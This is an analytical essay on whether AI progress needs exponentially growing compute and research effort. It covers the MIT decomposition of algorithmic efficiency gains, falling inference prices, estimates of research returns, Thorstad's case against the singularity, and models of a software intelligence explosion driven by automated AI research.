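Ho is suspicious of his own estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate they would differ about a millionfold in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. His 2024 study found a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which also seems like a lot.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace that 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025. They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. (This is a weak model. At that loss, it is about as uncertain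 as someone choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.)

| Component | What it does | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function | Transforms the signals between layers | 1.17-fold |
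| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Less than 1.05-fold |

Four of the newer components also saved less compute together than their separate results implied. Multiplying those results gives a 3.55-fold saving, but the measured saving was only 1.33-fold (or 2.7-fold using individual training runs instead of fitted curves). An old component may work badly in a model designed around newer ones, so replacing it alone can overstate the newer version's importance.

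Including the switch from LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017, to transformers raised the measured total to 7.9-fold. The team then added rough estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The combined total was about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

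### Improvements that need a bigger computer

The missing factor might come from improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger. To test this, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. An LSTM processes text in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access earlier tokens directly.

With a floor of 1.9 subtracted from both losses, the LSTMs' loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute, and the transformers' loss in proportion to C^(−0.093). To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

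In the experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extending the fitted lines to 2017 training budgets gives a saving of about 77-fold. By contrast, transformers with old components had almost the same exponent as those with new ones, so the savings in the table above hardly depend on scale.

The other scale-dependent improvement was the switch from Kaplan's rule for balancing model size and data to Hoffmann's. The two rules recommend similar models at small scales but increasingly different ones as compute grows. By the MIT team's formula, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets and about 8 at budgets ten times larger. This assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

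The team combined the results for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change since 2012 | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus make up 88 per cent of the total. For a developer who uses only 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget, the total saving would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

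### How reliable is the 88 per cent?

The weakest step is the extrapolation. The team's final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the 2023 compute budget is about five orders of magnitude larger. A small error in the exponents therefore changes the answer a lot. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total saving would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the saving.

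The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published little about large LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTMs could narrow their gap with transformers. Ho's estimate is still 6.5 times larger than the 3,360-fold total, perhaps because of better data or many small inventions that the team didn't test.

The study also shows that estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the model used as a reference. Suppose developers use the same mixture-of-experts transformer for years and only increase its training compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, because larger runs save more compute. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate by that measure is zero. An estimate that uses an old model as its reference can therefore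 show rapid algorithmic progress even if only compute has grown.

### Did growing compute shape the algorithms?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that many past gains were larger at larger scales, but suggest that this was because laboratories expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. They had little reason to look for the best algorithm for a fixed amount of compute. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that people invent what suits the resources they expect to have. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might turn to algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

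As Paul Christiano noted, chess programmers behaved in much this way because they wrote programs for the computers they had. The reply is therefore plausible, and it means we can't predict progress on fixed compute just by removing scale-dependent gains from the historical record.

But it doesn't show that good algorithms for fixed budgets remain to be found. Researchers first tried many of the components in the MIT study on models not much larger than the ones in its experiments. They had strong reason to look for methods that worked at that scale, yet together those components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. This is a reason to expect slower progress if compute stops growing, though a weaker one if the best-funded researchers were working on larger models.

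Researchers may also need large experiments to recognise a good algorithm, because one that would save a lot of compute in a large run may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small one.

### Better data and distillation

Better data may explain much of what the MIT experiments leave out. Ho, following the AI researcher Beren Millidge, thinks most of the gains credited to better algorithms may come from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text and add material written by other models for the tasks they care about.

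Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This is some of the best evidence against Hawkins in this area, but other resources didn't stay constant. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning, and Ho thinks better data explains the improvement more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

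Some of the apparent savings also depend on compute used to train other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. If the larger model took 100 units of compute, counting only the small model's 3 units gives a 33-fold saving, but producing both took 103 units. The saving is real for someone who already has the larger model and wants a smaller one. It doesn't help a developer who wants to surpass the best existing model, because there is no better model to imitate.

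Distillation may partly explain why capable models spread so quickly to cheap hardware. Open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

### The falling price of a fixed capability

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token, which he says fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But a lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, because one model may need far more tokens than another.

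Newer studies avoid this problem by measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) does this for five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. Altman's figure was slightly too low, at least for these tests.

The largest price falls are unusual. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75 per cent on a hard science test for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. They find that prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by 75-fold a year, and that the rate drops to 4.7-fold after two years. The cost of a given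 score also fell faster in maths (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

Other estimates depend on the test and the period. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calculated in August 2026 that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Earlier studies cited by *The Price of Progress* (2025) found falls in cost ranging from threefold per year on one maths contest to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

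None of these figures measures algorithmic efficiency alone, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner profits. *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) describes competition pushing AI companies to cut costs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are paying for some of the fall, because AI companies sell at a loss. Sellers can shrink their margins only so far, while better algorithms might keep lowering costs for longer.

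Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* explains that the team used the cheapest provider of each model, since a model's creator often charges much more. Prices fell five- to tenfold a year overall, according to *How much does it cost to think?* (2026). The team then looked only at open models, because anyone with suitable chips can run one, and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a fall of about threefold a year remained, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

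A rough calculation shows how these causes might add up to Roodman's figure. It uses the MIT estimate for algorithms and the recent 49 per cent yearly rise in chip performance per dollar.

| Cause | Yearly fall in price | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 43% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.5-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.9-fold | 41% |
| Total | 13-fold | 100% |

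The figures come from different models and years, so the last category might include faster algorithmic progress since 2025 as well as lower profit margins. The threefold estimate for algorithms may also be too high, because many small open models were trained on the outputs of larger ones.

Without better algorithms, developers can still lower the price of using a model by training a smaller one with more compute. By Hoffmann's formula, a model an eighth of Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss if it were trained on about 14 times as much text. Running it would take about an eighth as much compute per token, but training it would take 1.8 times as much.

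Lower prices haven't reduced total spending either. In an example from IMD (2026), the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to ten cents, but a job grows from one unit to 50, so the bill rises to five dollars. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, after thousands of its engineers began using a coding agent. This supports the second half of Altman's observation. But buying more AI because it is cheaper is different from needing more resources for the same capability, so the higher spending isn't evidence for Hawkins's claim.

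### How much of Hawkins' claim survives?

We can use the MIT results to estimate how fast AI would have progressed on a fixed amount of compute. At 10¹⁶ operations per training run, better algorithms made training about 20 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so effective compute would have doubled about every two and a half years. For developers whose budgets grew to 2023 levels, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 11 months. On a logarithmic scale, a developer with fixed compute would therefore have gotten a little over a third of the algorithmic gain that these developers got, and none of the gain from larger budgets.

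So even if most gains depend on scale, Hawkins was wrong that exponential growth always consumes exponentially growing resources, at least if we measure growth by effective compute and count only training compute as a resource, not the research effort behind the algorithms. But growth on fixed compute would have been much slower, and most of it would have come from the invention of the transformer, a single large jump that gives little assurance of steady doublings afterwards.

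Scale-dependent algorithms instead increase the benefit of extra compute. On the MIT team's curves, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. Hoffmann's team, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, found a steeper curve, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. Switching to transformers therefore greatly reduced how fast compute has to grow for a given rate of improvement, but each further halving still takes another 1,700-fold increase.

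If Cunningham and colleagues are right, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find better algorithms for those chips than the historical record suggests. The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 is consistent with this, but better data and spending on data may explain the improvement equally well.

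## Does algorithmic progress need ever more research effort?

Better algorithms save compute, but researchers have to find them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled every year between 2023 and 2025. If each improvement takes more research than the one before, AI developers have replaced exponential growth in compute with exponential growth in research effort. Hawkins' claim could then be right about research effort even where it is wrong about compute.

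### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for how research improves technology. Applied to AI algorithms, it is:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × effort^λ × efficiency^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help at any given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency grow twice as fast. If λ is ½, the same doubling makes it grow only 41 per cent faster, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

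The exponent β determines how much harder improvements get as algorithms get better. If β is 0, they don't get harder at all, and if β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, effort^λ has to rise exactly as fast as efficiency^β. Raising an exponentially growing quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so:

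λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of efficiency

Rearranging this gives the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort

These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. For a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1.

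### What each doubling costs

Suppose λ and β are both 1, so each researcher adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, and a laboratory with 100 researchers doubles algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 2 in a year. Doubling it again to 4 the next year takes 200 researchers, and reaching 8 the year after takes 400. If the laboratory keeps its staff at 100, efficiency rises by only 1 each year and reaches 11 after ten years, compared with 1,024 if it had doubled every year.

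The table repeats this calculation for other values of r, keeping λ at 1. Efficiency doubles in the first year in every row.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth in staff over ten years of yearly doublings | Efficiency after ten years with constant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 4 times | About a million-fold | 5.6 |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,024-fold | 11 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 32-fold | 26 |
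| 5 | 1.15 times | 4-fold | 95 |

With a high r, staff numbers can grow much more slowly and still sustain exponential progress, but for any finite r, even 5, they have to grow exponentially. So if the Jones model is right and people do the research, Hawkins' claim holds for research effort.

The stronger claim, that even steady gains need exponentially growing inputs, also depends on how gains are measured. With an r of 1, a team of constant size can raise efficiency by the same absolute amount every year. But for scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise steadily, effective compute has to grow by a constant percentage each year. If physical compute stays fixed, all of that growth has to come from better algorithms, so research effort has to grow exponentially.

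Human effort can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. A company with 5,000 researchers that tripled its research staff every year would need everyone on Earth after 13 years. AI systems might take over the research before then, and what happens next depends heavily on whether r is above or below 1.

### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. Its best data come from the chess program Stockfish. The paper converts Stockfish's rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computation, and measures effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on a shared network of computers.

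Stockfish's efficiency rose by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this shortcut can mislead when growth isn't steady. Fitting the full model to 255 data points gives an r of 0.83. At that value, 23 per cent more testing each year can sustain only about 19 per cent annual growth in efficiency. In the fitted model, the rest of the growth comes from easy improvements that hadn't yet run out.

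For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, so they used Bayesian statistics to estimate r. They started with a wide range of possible values, with a median of 1 and 90 per cent of the probability between about 0.03 and 37, and used the data to narrow it. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
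|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges in the last four rows contain 90 per cent of the probability. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it has the weakest basis. Nobody had directly measured how quickly SAT algorithms became more efficient. Fichte and colleagues had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law and assumed that the algorithms had also doubled in efficiency every two years.

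In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The estimate for language models was the highest, and its whole 90 per cent range was above 1. But Ho and Whitfill call both the data and the model flawed, and argue that only experiments are likely to improve the estimates much.

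### What counts as research effort?

Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, use "residual connections", a way of passing signals around a layer of the network, which researchers had developed for image recognition. A broader count would include such work, but also many papers that never helped language models. Broad counts usually grow more slowly than counts of a new field, which starts from almost nothing, so they tend to give a higher r.

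Papers also give little information about how much computing power researchers use. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They combined the two growth rates, weighting each by how much the company spends on it, which gives compute about two thirds of the weight. This weighting is valid if the company divides its budget efficiently.

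The next table shows r for three definitions of effort, calculated from their growth rates. The middle column is based on their threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the last on Anson Ho's more recent guess of tenfold.

| Definition of effort | r if efficiency triples yearly | r if efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Staff and compute, weighted by spending | 0.96 | 2.0 |
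| Compute only | 0.85 | 1.8 |

The same company's r ranges from 0.85 to 2.7, depending on the definition of effort and the estimate of progress. The column that uses Ho's tenfold figure is less consistent than the other, because that figure includes gains from better training data, but none of the three definitions counts spending on data as effort. Including that spending could lower r if it grew faster than the rest.

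All these figures also come from years when compute was growing. The MIT team's curves imply that the algorithmic gain would be only a little over a third as large if compute were fixed. If so, r would fall by the same proportion for the same research effort, and an estimate of 1.9 would become about 0.7.

Headcounts are becoming a worse measure of effort as AI systems do more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate of r that counts only people will be too high because it misses this effort. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on it.

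Even good measures of effort and efficiency wouldn't fully settle how much research effort speeds up progress. Researchers may also move into a field because it is already progressing quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but didn't find one.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and gives five reasons for doubting the growth that is supposed to follow:

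1. Such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find.
3. One slow step can hold up the whole process.
4. Growth runs into shortages of energy and money, and eventually into the laws of physics.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad argues that past growth isn't enough evidence of future growth, citing a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. He also points out that better hardware depends on mining, factories and power generation, and that nobody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. These bottlenecks are a good objection to an intelligence explosion that needs new hardware, but a weaker one to growth from software alone.

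His argument about computing power relies on Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in five fields. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He concludes that if intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence needs computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This holds if returns are logarithmic, but not if they follow a power law.

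Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible performance measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had yet done so. The following year, METR published its time horizons, which do show exponential growth, though it is doubtful whether twice the time horizon means twice the intelligence.

Diminishing research productivity is the reason that matters most for algorithms. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The fish near the surface bite easily and are caught first. The rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent,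 so growth per dollar fell by nearly half. His other main example is the growing research effort behind Moore's law.

Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this problem. He grants that they could handle large bodies of knowledge better than people, who need ever longer to learn what their predecessors discovered. But he thinks discoveries get harder mainly because any sensible researcher, human or AI, makes the easy ones first. In the Jones model, this means that replacing people with machines may increase research effort but leaves β above zero.

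He uses the same evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* modeled an intelligence explosion. Bostrom supposed that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, in line with Moore's law and progress in software. If AI systems then add their own growing effort, progress in this model accelerates without limit. Thorstad replies that research effort on chips was never constant. In the Jones model's terms, Bostrom assumed that β is zero, and the history of Moore's law is strong evidence against that.

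### How much harder do ideas get?

Thorstad's examples show that progress gets harder, but whether an explosion happens depends on how much harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary field in which the first doubling of efficiency takes two research papers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, r is about 0.63. If they take three and four and a half, r is about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But a workforce that doubles whenever efficiency doubles would fall further behind if the number of papers needed triples each time, and get further ahead if it rises by half.

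Under Moore's law, transistor counts rose roughly as the fifth power of research effort, so r was about 5, far above any of the central estimates for AI software. Thorstad is right that chip companies needed exponentially more research, but each doubling took only slightly more of it than the last. He could fairly answer that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. Drug research looks much worse, since companies had to spend over 40 times as much to keep finding new drugs at the same rate.

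Thorstad also argues that even slightly diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of self-improvement. The arithmetic is right, since with an r of 2, the 21st doubling of efficiency takes about 1,000 times as much research as the first. But by then efficiency has risen a millionfold, so if AI systems did the research, the same chips could do far more of it.

In some cases, the evidence that research drives growth is weaker than it looks. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues, but when Erdil and colleagues reanalysed their data for the US economy, they couldn't rule out that additional researchers had no effect on productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that 66 yearly observations contained only about as much information as three would if the two had moved independently. If additional researchers had no effect, their rising number would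 not show that ideas were getting harder to find. It seems unlikely that additional researchers have no effect in AI, but the reanalysis is a reason to distrust precise values of r on either side.

Chan and colleagues accept that diminishing returns work against an intelligence explosion but think they probably wouldn't prevent one, because the central estimates of r for AI are above 1. They describe the evidence as limited and the models as simplified. Their conclusion also depends on the estimates based on papers, since r is almost exactly at the threshold with Ho and Whitfill's figures for staff and compute at OpenAI.

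An acceleration could also matter even if it were too short to fit Thorstad's definition. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That would be a dramatic change, but far less than growth through many orders of magnitude.

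As long as people do the research, Thorstad's argument describes the problem well, and exponential progress takes exponentially more effort. The replies to him depend on AI systems supplying that effort. Even if they do, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective value of r could be about a third of their estimates if compute for experiments stayed fixed, which would put every estimate below 1.

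## Can AI that does AI research grow without more hardware?

Exponential progress in algorithms takes ever more research, but AI systems could supply that research without more people or chips. If the resulting feedback loop were strong enough, AI could improve exponentially on a constant supply of chips and electricity, and Hawkins would be wrong about matter and energy.

### The simplest case

Suppose the stock of chips never changes and AI systems do all AI research. In the Jones model:

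growth rate of efficiency = θ × effort^λ × efficiency^(−β)

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to efficiency. Replacing effort with k × efficiency, where k is a constant, gives:

growth rate of efficiency = c × efficiency^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant equal to θ × k^λ. If λ equals β, the exponent is zero, so the growth rate stays the same and efficiency grows exponentially on constant hardware. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Since r = λ / β, the threshold is r = 1.

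Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets λ to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With an r of ½, efficiency grows only linearly. With an r of 2, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. Growth is steadily exponential only if r is exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. Growth on fixed hardware would therefore probably either slow or accelerate until something stopped it. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into physical and computational limits.

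Chan and colleagues use this model to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months progress is ten times as fast, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

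That timetable depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume it at most doubles the pace. With a λ of ½ and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 44 months instead of 17. It also requires efficiency to rise about 15-million-fold, compared with about 370-fold in the original example, so algorithms might well reach a limit first.

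It is also doubtful that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. If algorithms need less compute to run, a company can run proportionally more copies. But the estimates of r measure reductions in the compute needed for training, which lead to better systems rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that these reductions raise the effective number of researchers by the same proportion, and admit that the assumption is questionable.

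Full automation would also bring a large one-off jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of two million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems as good as top experts needed no more compute to run than today's models. This estimate counts all the compute OpenAI uses to run models, including for customers. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. With a λ of ½, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 32 times as fast at first, even if r were below 1 and the speed-up later faded.

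### Can more researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

These millions of AI researchers would have to share the experimental compute that thousands of people use now. How much they could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows total research effort when the number of researchers grows and experimental compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

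| Number of researchers | σ = ½ | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is ½, even an unlimited number of researchers can only double total effort, because they can't run enough experiments. When σ is 2, careful thought can replace most experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

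Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. An experiment of that size has therefore become more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

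The two estimates have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which estimate is right. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10 per cent of research and development compute. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong. The estimate near zero is especially sensitive to this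 assumption, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

Better algorithms don't obviously remove this bottleneck. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also advance the best models, so researchers may have to test ideas on more capable models than before. Learning more from small experiments would help. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a full training run were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But a single such improvement raises the limit on progress only once. To sustain growth on fixed hardware, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same compute.

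### Are AI systems getting better at choosing experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 human experts. The model or expert described each experiment, and the same AI coding agent ran it on a single H100 chip. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needed ten, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

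The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. If real AI research followed the same trend, a fixed stock of chips would become about 16 times as useful for experiments each year.

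The models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. Scores often rise slowly late in a run, so a model that would finish only slightly ahead of an expert can reach the expert's final score much sooner. This saves valuable time, but it is different from finding solutions that experts would miss.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this is weak evidence that models are less original than people. But it does mean the rapid trend comes from making better use of existing ideas, and such gains might run out.

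The tasks were also much tidier than research at AI companies. All ran on one chip and could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so the results suggest that models start from a lower level on messier tasks, but not that they improve more slowly.

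### How much of the research can AI do?

AI systems already do a large share of the work at leading AI companies. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. With only high-level supervision, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

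In the simplest model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

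Neither is enough by itself. If only efficiency improves, people doing the remaining tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same limited supply of AI labour has to cover all of them. If human researchers and AI labour are both fixed in number except for gains in efficiency, the most that research effort can rise is:

1 / (share of tasks that only people can do)^(1 / (1 − σ))

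Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task can replace progress on another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent of them, the maximum is about 370-fold. If progress on one task can't replace progress on another at all (a σ of zero), the maximums for the same shares are twofold and tenfold.

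Anthropic's 26 per cent would imply a maximum speedup of about 2.2 times at Tadepalli's value of σ. This estimate is rough because it ignores the help AI gives people with the other 74 per cent. But it shows why AI can do much of the work without speeding up research enormously, and why automating the last few tasks could matter far more than automating the first half.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for progress in efficiency and in capability, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1. He divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff (0.86) to get an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he assumes that the time horizon determines which tasks AI can do, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to represent the mix of tasks in AI research. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60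 per cent of the remaining human work. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software, and arrives at a capability return of 3.45.

The lower of the two returns decides the outcome. Here that is the efficiency return, which at 1.07 is barely above the threshold of 1. When Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, the efficiency return was the lower one in 80 per cent of cases. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases, but he stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion.

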